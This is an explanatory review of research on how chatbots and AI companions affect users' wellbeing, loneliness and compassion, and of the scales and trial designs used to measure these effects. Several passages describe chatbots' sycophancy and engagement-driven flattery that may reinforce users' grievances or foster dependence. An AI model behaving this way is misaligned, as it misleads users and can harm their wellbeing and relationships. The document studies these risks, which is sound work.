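# Effects of conversational AI on wellbeing and compassion, and how to measure them

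## What could a chatbot change in a person, and why do people disagree about it?

Conversational AI is any artificial intelligence system that a person talks with by text or voice. For decades these programs, commonly called chatbots, followed prewritten scripts and soon produced nonsense when a user strayed from them. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast quantities of it, can talk about nearly anything. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, a large part of the public has started using them, mostly to help with work, look up facts and make plans. People also talk to them about grief, loneliness, quarrels with a partner and what they owe to others. Researchers want to know how those conversations affect people, and they start from sharply different expectations.

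### Assistants, companions and guides

Part of the difficulty is that people talk about their feelings to several kinds of system. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, help with whatever the user brings, including feelings. AI companions, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, provide friendship, romance or company. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young users by the British research institute Autonomy, describes companion apps as usually having a human-like avatar, a personality the user can adjust, and a long-term memory that lets the relationship continue from day to day.

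An AI guide, or coach, gives the user exercises or advice for reaching a stated goal. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and personal growth, describes several. Vivibot led young adult cancer survivors through exercises in goal-setting, kindness and mindfulness. Sunny prompted users to send their friends messages of appreciation. Other guides hold structured conversations about gratitude or savouring a good moment.

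These categories overlap. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) describes mixed-use companion sites, which offer romance, coaching, mental health support and personal support, and reports that visitors stay longer and return more often than on purely romantic or sexual sites. A general assistant also becomes a companion or coach when someone uses it as one, and most emotional use comes about this way.

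The clearest evidence for that comes from a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample built to match the census, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% had turned to a general-purpose assistant and only 5% to a system designed for companionship. (Respondents could tick several products, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey.) That is about 22 in every 100 adults for general-purpose assistants and fewer than two for dedicated companions.

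Other British estimates of companion use are much higher. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had at some time used an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of those people had used one only once or twice, but about 9% of the whole sample were weekly users. The gap is partly due to the questions, since this survey counts someone who once tried Character.AI for fun and the other does not. Recruitment may also contribute. Enock and Margetts used an online panel in which 93% had used a chatbot, whereas the British government's science department, DSIT, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. Those two questions cover different periods, but the size of the difference suggests that online panels overstate use. Estimates for general assistants vary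 less. Among people who use a chatbot at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that 31% use it for personal or emotional support at least occasionally and 45% never do. Use for support is higher among women and younger adults.

US figures also need careful reading. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Within the group, 32% had discussed their feelings, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. People who had turned to AI when lonely therefore make up about 5% of US adults online. ChatGPT, a general assistant, was again far more widely used than Character.AI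 (83% of the group compared with 8%).

Young people are heavier users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media, found that 72% of 1,060 teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month (MediaPost, *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*). Autonomy estimates that English-language companion apps reach 68 million people a month worldwide and over 16 million a day.

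There seems to be no comparable national figure for AI guides. The closest figure is the number of people who use an ordinary assistant as an adviser. For example, 38% of Elon's group had asked one for advice on relationships, friendships or life choices.

### What might change

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them. Researchers measure it mainly through life satisfaction, mood and symptoms of distress such as anxiety. Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants, while social isolation is having little actual contact with others, whether or not one minds. Some economists call isolation "objective loneliness", which can be confusing. Empathy is understanding or sharing what another person feels. Compassion goes beyond empathy and means noticing another person's suffering, being moved by it and wanting to relieve it. A prosocial attitude is a tendency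 to value or help others, and prosocial behaviour is actually helping them.

Suppose that Ruth lives above Martin, who has just broken his hip. Ruth is content with her life on the whole, so her wellbeing is fairly high. She is not isolated, because she spends all day among colleagues, but she feels lonely because she has nobody she could ring in a crisis. Martin sees only his daughter, on Sundays, and wants no more company than that, so he is isolated but not lonely. When Ruth hears him struggling on the stairs, she feels empathy if she can tell how much it hurts and how much he hates being slow. She might still just turn up the radio because the sound upsets her. If she wants his pain to ease, she feels compassion. If she would tell a survey that neighbours ought to help each other, she has a prosocial attitude, which many people hold without acting on it. Carrying his shopping up is prosocial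 behaviour, and she might do that without any compassion, because another neighbour is watching.

A chatbot could change any of these without changing the others. Ruth might talk to one every evening and feel better for it, but spend even less time with people she could have got to know, and never knock on Martin's door. Researchers who measured only her mood would count this as a success.

### Rival predictions

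Talking to a chatbot about a problem could help because putting a worry into words makes it clearer, and the reply may pick out a detail or suggest a next step. The person can then stop dwelling on it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) call this the support mechanism in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for a French trial. If this holds, life satisfaction and mood should rise and loneliness should fall. They contrast it with rumination, the habit of going over the same problem repeatedly without getting closer to resolving it. A chatbot can keep responding long after a friend would have tired or changed the subject, so a person can dwell on a grievance for hours longer. In that case, wellbeing would stay flat or get worse.

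The two are hard to tell apart from outside because, as Fréget and colleagues point out, people may come to put a higher price on their access to AI even if their wellbeing doesn't improve. Popularity is therefore weak evidence. Reported relief is also weak evidence. In the Elon survey, 77% of AI companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after an exchange, and 16% said they feel worse, but these people chose to use AI in this way, and someone who ruminates may well feel a little better each time.

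Chatbots could also strengthen or weaken a person's ties to others. They might complement human contact, since someone who has calmed down or rehearsed a hard conversation may be readier to see friends and easier company when they do. Or they might replace it, since a chatbot answers at once, at any hour, and needs no support in return, which can make a friend who takes two days to reply seem like hard work. People may then see their friends less without having decided to. Researchers can count relevant outcomes, such as dinners eaten alone and meetings with friends in a week. The effect depends largely on what the time with the chatbot displaces, since an hour that would have been spent watching television doesn't reduce time with friends.

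Surveys have not settled whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or substitutes for them. Gault reports that the Gallup researchers say their data cannot show which it does. Most of the AI companion users in Elon's survey (59%) would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, and 11% prefer AI, but people do not always spend their time as they would prefer. Enock, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), asks when conversations with AI complement other sources of support and when they risk replacing relationships. This seems a better question than which of the two happens, because both could happen to different people.

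A chatbot could also change a person's attitudes towards others. It can explain the other side of a dispute more calmly than the other party would in person, and a guide like Sunny prompts kind acts directly, which might widen a person's sympathies. But the conversation might instead confirm the user's own side, since the chatbot has only one party's account and may be prone to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user whether or not the facts warrant it. Two people's answers to Elon's open questions show how easily a conversation could do either. One had told the AI about a troubled relationship and asked it "what did I do wrong?" The other, who argues with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate, wrote that "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." The validation is deserved if the boyfriend is in the wrong, but otherwise it may reinforce grievances that the couple might have resolved.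 Fréget and colleagues raise this as a possibility, not a forecast, and think it more likely among users who see the AI as biased towards their view. In Elon's group, 35% said that their AI at times agrees with them too much.

### The hopeful case and the worried case

Hope about chatbots comes largely from psychologists who study how to raise wellbeing, and from many users. Vannoy and colleagues think AI may do most good where it supports human capacities and relationships rather than replacing them. They see a chatbot as a training partner that can adapt an exercise to the person, give immediate feedback, and let someone practise a difficult conversation many times without the social consequences of getting it wrong. The case is strongest for people who have nobody else. One of Elon's respondents described living "a very isolated life due to my health conditions" and relying on AI for social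 needs. A good friend would be better, but that person's alternative to the chatbot on a given evening is being alone. In the same survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and a person who tells a chatbot about a suicidal thought may be safer than one who tells no one.

The worried view starts from how developers make these systems. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers typically train models to win human approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and that people then use them for months. Training of this kind rewards whatever pleases quickly, flattery and warmth included, even if the same behaviour does no good over a year. The sociologist Carrigan, in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, postulates a pipeline from practical use to conversation, from conversation to companionship, and from there to dependence, and expects every step to become more common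 as companies optimise their models for engagement. Common Sense Media has gone furthest in practical terms: CHC, a children's mental health organisation, relays its recommendation that nobody under 18 should use AI companions at all. The wider public is doubtful too. Only 12% of Britons thought a chatbot would make a good therapist, according to YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at?*

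The worry is hard to dismiss because users may not notice the harm. Each conversation may be pleasant, but it may take the place of a call to another person. A companion that needs nothing also gives its user no practice in giving. One of Elon's respondents, who was not hostile to AI, said, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." If this is right, a person could become both less lonely and less considerate, and the hopeful and the worried would each have evidence for their view.

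Some of the disagreement is shallower than it looks, because hopeful and worried writers have different cases in mind. Hopeful writers tend to picture a guide with a definite purpose and a user who has nobody to call. Worried writers tend to picture a companion app whose owner profits from longer sessions, and a fifteen-year-old who does have friends. Both could be right about their own case. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, separates evidence on therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured treatment, from evidence on open-ended companions for this reason. The real conflict is over ordinary adults who confide in a general assistant for months, a case that lies between these two and accounts for most current use.

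### Putting the predictions to the test

Comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who don't cannot show which of these predictions is right, because the two groups probably differed before anyone used a chatbot. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some participants to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and in everything else. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what the researchers had them do.

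Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations (SD), dividing the gap between the groups by the usual spread of scores. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2 points, a gain of 0.2 points is 0.1 SD. That gain would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 54% of people. Fréget and colleagues describe an effect of 0.1 SD as a common benchmark in survey experiments.

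## How are wellbeing, loneliness and compassion measured?

Most studies of conversational AI measure its effects with questionnaires, which psychologists call scales. Participants rate a few statements about themselves, and researchers turn the answers into points and add or average them. Readers need to know what a point stands for to judge whether an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) matters. Scales work fairly well for loneliness and mood, because people can usually tell whether they feel lonely or low, but less well for compassion, because almost everyone likes to think of themselves as kind.

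### Life satisfaction, mood and distress

The shortest instrument is a single question: how satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? Fréget and colleagues make it a main outcome of their French trial. Answers to one question are noisy, since someone may pick 6 today and 7 tomorrow for no reason, but they agree reasonably well with longer scales. Cheung and Lucas (2014), in *Assessing the Validity of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, found correlations of 0.62 to 0.64 with a five-question scale (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The question also covers a person's whole life, which matters more than noise in a study of a few weeks. A chatbot that makes someone's evenings easier may not change how they judge their job, marriage and health. The French trial also includes two questions about how happy and how depressed people felt yesterday.

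The World Health Organization's WHO-5 consists of five positive statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". Respondents rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. Moving one answer by one step therefore changes the score by 4 points. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change, which is two or three steps. A large trial might detect an average gain of only 2 points, which would result if half the participants raised one answer by one step.

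Doctors also use WHO-5 to screen for depression, treating a score below 50 as a warning. According to *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospitals, the scale detects 93% of people with depression and correctly clears 83% of those without it. In a group of 100 people of whom 10 are depressed, it would find nine and wrongly flag about 15 others. So the scale is better suited to comparing the averages of two groups than to counting how many people a chatbot has made depressed.

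PHQ-4 measures symptoms directly, with two questions on depression and two on anxiety. Kroenke and colleagues introduced it in 2009 in *An Ultra-Brief Screening Scale for Anxiety and Depression*, and Kirk and colleagues call it "PHQ-GAD-4". People rate how often they have felt, for example, down or hopeless, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 12, and *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students* treats 6 or more as a sign of a possible disorder. Most people score far lower. *Standardization of the Colombian version of the PHQ-4 in the general population* reports averages of 1.27 in Colombia and 1.76 in Germany. A score of 1 can fall by only one point but can rise by eleven, so in a sample of ordinary adults PHQ-4 can show much larger harms than benefits.

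### Loneliness and social ties

The best-known loneliness scales are named after the University of California, Los Angeles. The revised version of 1980 has 20 statements, too many for a telephone survey, so *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) cut it to three questions. They ask how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. The answers are hardly ever (1), some of the time (2) and often (3), so totals run from 3 to 9. Most researchers call this scale UCLA-3. Among 2,182 older Americans, its internal consistency, a measure of how closely the answers are correlated, was 0.72 out of 1, which is good for so few questions.

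Suppose the SD of UCLA-3 scores in a trial is 2 points, and talking to a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, or 0.2 points on average. This could happen if one person in five moved one answer by one step, say from feeling left out "often" to "some of the time", and the other four did not change. It could also happen if one person in twenty fell by four points, for instance from 9 to 5, which would be a great change in that person's life, and the rest did not change. The average can't distinguish these cases, so a study also has to report how the changes were distributed across participants.

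The SD differs between samples. It was 1.34 in the American survey, where 0.10 SD would be only 0.13 points, equivalent to about two people in fifteen changing one answer by one step. Cut-offs can also mislead. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* classifies totals of 3 to 5 as not lonely and 6 to 9 as lonely, so a single changed answer can move someone out of the lonely group.

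UCLA-8 has eight statements, each answered on a four-point scale from never to often, and the score is the average of the answers, from 1 to 4. The form UCLA publishes includes "There is no one I can turn to" and "I am an outgoing person". Disagreeing with the second raises the loneliness score, so the scale overstates how lonely contented introverts are. None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", which reduces the bias from people's reluctance to admit loneliness, according to *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees*.

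Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue in *Reclassifying the UCLA 'Loneliness' Scales* that the 20-item scale mixes the feeling of loneliness with a judgement about one's social network. Hughes and colleagues drew the three questions in UCLA-3 from the part about the feeling, so Maher and colleagues think it is wrong to call UCLA-3 a short form of the longer scale. Their data suggest that UCLA-3 measures the feeling very well, since it correlated 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely" after they corrected for error and bias. The French trial uses UCLA-3 and Kirk and colleagues used UCLA-8, so the two trials' results could disagree partly because the scales measure somewhat different things.

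Researchers measure social ties separately from loneliness, often with Lubben-6. *Performance of an Abbreviated Version of the Lubben Social Network Scale* (Lubben and colleagues, 2006) tested this scale on older Europeans. Respondents report how many relatives they hear from at least monthly, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests isolation. Martin, who has one daughter and no friends, would score 3 on Lubben-6 but could also score 3 on UCLA-3, the lowest possible loneliness. Ruth might score as isolated on Lubben-6 and lonely on UCLA-3. She spends her days with other people, but Lubben-6 counts colleagues only if she considers them friends.

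These two kinds of measure are only weakly related. Hughes and colleagues compared loneliness with marital status, living arrangements, volunteering and other signs of social contact, and none of them explained more than 5% of the differences in loneliness between people. Lubben-6 scores also change slowly, since few people gain or lose a confidant in four weeks. An unchanged score after a month of using a chatbot is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot has no effect on a person's social life.

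The scales for mood and loneliness also overlap. When Kirk and colleagues analysed all 23 questions from WHO-5, PHQ-4, UCLA-8 and Lubben-6 together, the questions fell into two groups, one for emotional health, which included some of the loneliness questions, and one for social health. A trial that reports better wellbeing, less depression and less anxiety may therefore have measured the same improvement three times.

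### Dependence and problematic use

Scales for unhealthy attachment to a chatbot are newer, and researchers have adapted much of their content from work on other attachments. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two of them in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. One measures emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. The other measures problematic use, which covers excessive and compulsive use that damages health or social life. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) attributes the first scale to work by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) on emotional dependence on other people, and the second to the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale of Yu and colleagues (2024).

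Most participants score close to the minimum on measures of dependence and problematic use. After a week of use, average dependence in the trial was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average problematic use was 1.20, where the lowest possible score is also 1. If a few people develop serious problems while nearly everyone else stays near the minimum, the average will barely change. The people with problems may also understate them, as people with other compulsive habits often do.

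Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate milder statements from 0 to 100, such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Milder wording picks up smaller differences, but it also picks up ordinary fondness. Their measure of reliance combines wishing one could talk to the AI about problems between sessions with having used its information or acted on its advice. Someone who tried the AI's suggestion for sleeping better would score higher, even if they weren't dependent on it in a worrying way.

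### Compassion from whom, and towards whom?

Papers on chatbots use the words "empathy" and "compassion" for four different things: how compassionate the AI sounds, how the user feels towards the AI, how the user feels towards other people, and what the user does for them.

*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) measured how compassionate AI replies sound. Thirty people rated replies to nine situations, such as telling a patient about a serious illness, from 1 (not at all compassionate) to 5 (very compassionate). Replies that ChatGPT and Claude produced in January 2024 averaged 4.1, and replies by healthcare professionals averaged 2.6. Some of the gap probably reflects length, because longer replies tended to get higher ratings and the professionals, whom the researchers recruited online, spent only 8 to 15 minutes on all nine. The study did not test whether reading a compassionate reply makes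 anyone more compassionate.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines people's feelings towards an AI. Its 244 participants labelled 20 images with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the remaining eight wrong, then apologised. Participants felt more empathy for the chatbot, and were more willing to support it, when it had a human identity or expressed emotion. The paper calls this prosocial behaviour, which it may be, though it was directed at a program rather than a person.

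Fang and colleagues asked participants about several perceptions of the chatbot and found that these correlated with different outcomes. Participants who thought ChatGPT recognised their troubles and showed concern socialised slightly more with people by the end of the trial, whereas those who saw it as a friend socialised slightly less. These correlations could have many causes, but a single score for "empathy" would have hidden them. Studies also need separate measures of how kind people find a chatbot, how much compassion they feel for it, how much compassion they report for strangers, and whether they help others, because someone could score highly on the first three and never help a neighbour.

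### Scales of compassion

Several established scales measure compassion and empathy. *Compassionate Love for Close Others and Humanity* (Sprecher and Fehr, 2005) introduced the Compassionate Love Scale, which has one version about family and friends and another about strangers and humanity at large. *The Development of the Santa Clara Brief Compassion Scale* (Hwang, Plante and Lackey, 2008) shortened the version about strangers, and the short and full versions correlated at 0.96. *Development and Psychometric Properties of the Sussex-Oxford Compassion Scales* (Gu, Baer and colleagues, 2020) introduced one scale for compassion towards others and one for compassion towards oneself. *The Development and Validation of a Scale to Measure Self-Compassion* (Neff, 2003) introduced the Self-Compassion Scale. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (Davis, 1980) measures empathy.

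| Scale | Statements | Rating | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate Love Scale | 21 | 1–7 | I spend a lot of time concerned about the wellbeing of humankind |
| Santa Clara Brief Compassion Scale | 5 | 1–7 | I often have tender feelings towards strangers in need |
| Sussex-Oxford scale, for others | 20 | 1–5 | I can tell that people are distressed before they say so |
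| Interpersonal Reactivity Index | 28 | 0–4 | I try to see everyone's side of a disagreement |
| Self-Compassion Scale | 26 | 1–5 | I try to be loving towards myself when I am in pain |

The Santa Clara scale takes about a minute, so it suits a trial with many other questions. But all five statements are about strangers or people in general, so it could miss a user who has become colder to his wife. It also mixes tender feelings with the value a person places on helping. The Sussex-Oxford scale for others separates five parts of compassion: noticing suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating the discomfort this causes, and acting or wanting to act. This lets researchers see which part has changed, but it requires four times as many questions.

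The Interpersonal Reactivity Index has four parts of seven statements each, covering perspective-taking, concern for others, absorption in fiction, and personal distress in tense situations. Adding the four scores into one total makes little sense. Ruth, who turned up the radio because the sound of Martin's struggle upset her, would score high on personal distress, which would raise her total and make her look more empathetic. *Empathy AI in healthcare* lists the index among tools that researchers misuse, because they treat it as a measure of empathy although it isn't presented as one.

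Self-compassion is a separate outcome from compassion for others. A guide might teach someone to forgive herself for snapping at her children without making her snap any less. Half the statements in Neff's self-compassion scale are negative. They describe harsh self-judgement, feeling cut off and dwelling on failures, and researchers reverse the answers before adding them up. Muris and Petrocchi (2017) argue in *Protection or Vulnerability?* that these statements overlap with symptoms of mental illness. A guide that lifts someone's low mood could therefore raise their score without teaching them self-compassion.

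### How a compassion score can rise without compassion

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The admirable answer to a statement about tender feelings for strangers is obvious, so people may exaggerate. If everyone exaggerates equally, a randomised comparison still works because the exaggeration cancels out between groups, although high initial scores leave less room for improvement. The comparison fails if the chatbot changes how much people exaggerate. A week of conversations about kindness could easily make participants keener to appear kind, and they may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

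Researchers also need to separate states from traits. A state is how someone feels now, and a trait is how that person usually is. Loneliness behaves largely like a trait. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart. Most compassion scales also measure traits, using statements about what a person "often" feels or "tends" to do. Ten minutes of conversation is too short to change a person's habits, so if their score rises afterwards, they are more likely to be in a good mood or to have just been thinking about times they were kind. A question about how someone feels towards a particular person right now suits a short experiment better, and a trait scale suits a follow-up some months later.

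A subtler problem arises with AI guides, because their lessons can resemble the questionnaire. If a guide spends two weeks explaining that suffering is part of every human life, its users may agree more strongly with a statement to that effect on the Sussex-Oxford scale. They may have become more compassionate, or they may just have learnt which answer is correct. Scores can also be misleadingly low. Someone who has learnt how much compassion demands may notice for the first time how rarely he listens, and give himself a lower score just as he begins to improve. Psychologists use the term "response shift" for such changes in the standards by which people judge themselves. Researchers can reduce the problem by using questions whose wording the guide never covered, asking for examples ("when did you last help a neighbour, and what did you do?"), or measuring what people do.

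### Measures that depend less on self-description

In experience sampling, researchers prompt participants by phone several times a day to record their mood and who is with them. Participants report their feelings soon after having them, which removes most errors of memory. But people tend to ignore prompts when they are busy or arguing, so the records miss some of the most important moments. Kirk and colleagues had participants record their mood immediately before and after conversations. Such ratings can show a conversation's immediate effect on mood, but not how participants felt later.

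Counting events leaves less room for interpretation. The French trial counts solitary lunches and dinners, and meetings with friends or relatives, over the past week. These counts still rely on memory, and they don't measure the quality of the time spent. They would record Martin's peaceful supper as isolation and dinner with a spouse who watches television throughout as company. The number of solitary lunches may also mostly reflect whether someone works from home.

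Usage logs don't rely on users' memory. Fang and colleagues used them to find that participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with individuals ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Phang and colleagues had a language model label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that no employee had to read them. They compared the labels with survey answers from some users, and the two broadly agreed. Automatic labels are sometimes wrong, and if one message is enough to label a whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be labelled by mistake. One company's logs also omit what users do elsewhere, such as using a rival's chatbot or calling a friend afterwards.

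Some measures track whether people give up time or money. To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. To measure generosity, they gave participants a £5 bonus and had them discuss with the AI whether to donate part of it to charity. They have kept the donation results for a separate paper. Giving away one's own money is better evidence of a prosocial disposition than agreeing with a statement about generosity. But when the user has just discussed the donation with the AI, a gift may show that the AI is persuasive rather than that the user cares more. A small windfall is also easy to give away, and someone who donates generously may still be impatient at home.

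Economic games can measure generosity through a standardised choice. In the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Engel, 2011) found that people give away about 28% on average. Researchers can run such games cheaply online and compare the results across many studies. However, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) found that the games poorly predicted behaviour outside them. Compassion often takes time and attention, which a two-minute game does not require.

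Friends and partners can report on behaviour that a questionnaire or a game misses, such as whether someone listens during an argument, but loneliness is partly hidden from them. Maher and colleagues had 352 people, in pairs of partners, friends or relatives, rate themselves and each other. On the three-item loneliness scale, self-ratings correlated 0.47 with the other person's ratings, compared with 0.72 between people's own answers 10 to 14 days apart. A partner may be a better judge of considerate behaviour, because they are the person it is aimed at. But a partner who knows about the chatbot may resent it or hope that it is working, and rate accordingly. The method is also hardest to use with the people for whom a chatbot might matter most, since someone like Ruth may have nobody to nominate.

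## Which studies can show that a chatbot caused the change?

A good scale can show that people have changed, but not what changed them. In September 2017, for example, ten people in Hong Kong each spent 10 to 15 minutes with Sophia, a humanoid robot that talked with them about consciousness and led them in meditation. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports that the participants felt more love and were in a better mood afterwards, and that their hearts beat more slowly. The study had no control group, so these changes could have had several other causes. Most features of a good trial are meant to rule out such causes.

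### The Loving AI pilot

The team came from Hanson Robotics (which makes the robot Sophia), the OpenCog Foundation (which develops AI software) and the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California. They wanted robots to express unconditional love and to help people towards "self-transcendence", roughly a concern with causes larger than oneself. They hoped everyone on the planet might eventually have such a companion.

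Participants filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after talking with Sophia in a private room, where a videographer filmed them. They wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat throughout. On average, they reported more love after the conversation, particularly for robots, and a more pleasant mood. Every participant's heart rate fell, including that of a man who had written "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire. Goertzel and colleagues call the pilot "an exciting success", but they call its results "preliminary and inconclusive" because the study was so small and had no matched controls.

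Perhaps the participants benefited from sitting quietly. Most people's hearts slow down when they sit still with their eyes closed, whether or not a robot tells them to. One participant, who later described a transcendent experience, had spent about eight minutes of his session in silence, apparently because a fault had stopped the robot from talking. Novelty may also have helped, since meeting a famous robot is more exciting the first time. People who expect meditation to relax them may relax for that reason alone.

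Another possibility is demand effects, where participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who answers questions about love, meets a robot that talks lovingly, and then gets the same questions again can easily guess. Goertzel and colleagues point out that participants did not report more arousal, and say they would have worried if every answer had moved in a positive direction. This is only slightly reassuring, because a participant who wanted to please a team teaching meditation would report more love and a better mood, but would have no reason to report more arousal.

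The last rival explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average when measured again. Someone who arrives flustered will probably be calmer half an hour later, with or without a robot. The problem is worse in studies that recruit lonely people, since some of them will have joined in an unusually bad month. Suppose a study recruits people whose loneliness is 1 SD above average. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between scores a year apart, so these people would be only about 0.73 SD above average a year later, even without any help. That apparent improvement of 0.27 SD is nearly three times the common benchmark of 0.1 SD.

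The team's next paper did not solve these problems. *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* (Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, 2018) first describes 26 people who talked with Sophia, again without a control group. In a second experiment, 35 people talked with Sophia, with an animated version of the robot on a screen, or with its voice alone. Feelings of love rose again, but the improvement in mood was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced one as large. The voice alone produced little or no increase in love, which the team takes as evidence that the technology, rather than a wish to please, caused the changes. But the team does not report assigning people to the three versions at random, and each version had only about a dozen users. People may also feel more pressure to report love when facing an attentive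 robot than when facing a blank laptop.

### What should the comparison group do?

Random assignment to a control group accounts for regression to the mean, because regression affects both groups equally. The trial may also rule out novelty, expectation and the benefits of sitting quietly as explanations, depending on what the control group does.

In the French trial, the control group carried on as usual, including with any AI they already used. This design is suited to testing what happens when someone persuades ordinary people to talk to a chatbot about their lives every day. But any difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or from spending a month thinking about one's problems daily. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect.

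A journaling group helps to separate the effect of a chatbot from the effect of putting one's day into words. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another student, or writing short journal entries. If the chatbot users had become less lonely than the journal writers, the cause would probably have been more than the writing. However, the journal entry was only one sentence a day, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), so the tasks also differed in time and effort. The students who texted each other let Li test whether a chatbot is as good as a person. Li paired them at random, so the human partner did not have the advantage of already being a friend.

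Having the control group play a game controls for the effect of a pleasant daily ritual on one's phone. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed words by themselves into an app that offered something new each day, gave out rewards and advertised a subscription. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. The tasks were matched unusually carefully, but every activity has some effect of its own. Friends compare Wordle scores, and some players attributed a mind to the game.

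Other researchers give everyone an AI and vary what it does. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships and got advice, while a control group chatted about hobbies. This comparison separates the effect of discussing a personal problem from the effect of having a conversation. Two to three weeks later, the groups' wellbeing did not differ. Because both groups talked to GPT-4o, this result does not show whether talking to it helps, harms or does nothing. The control was also not fully neutral, because 59.5% of the hobby group later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 75.6% of the others.

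Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with debates about UK policy. Knowledge at Wharton, an American business school's magazine, describes a more precise comparison, in which researchers prompted a chatbot to be useless, helpful, or both helpful and empathetic. This design can show whether helpfulness, empathy, or both matter.

The same chatbot could therefore do better than no activity, no better than keeping a diary, and worse than a conversation with a stranger. The claim that a chatbot "reduces loneliness" is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison group did.

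### Encouraging people to start

Researchers can't make people confide in a chatbot for a month, so in an encouragement design they ask a randomly chosen group to do it. The public registration of the French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes the treatment group as "nudged" to have daily conversations. Participants kept their own count of the days they complied, and the researchers never saw what they wrote to the chatbot.

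Some people who are asked to use a chatbot don't, and some who aren't asked use one anyway. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to talk to a chatbot every day and ask nothing of another 100. In the first group, 60 people talk to one every day, and in the second, 20 do. At the end, the first group scores 0.2 points higher on average than the second on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale. This difference is the effect of being asked, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone in the first group, including the 40 who didn't do as asked.

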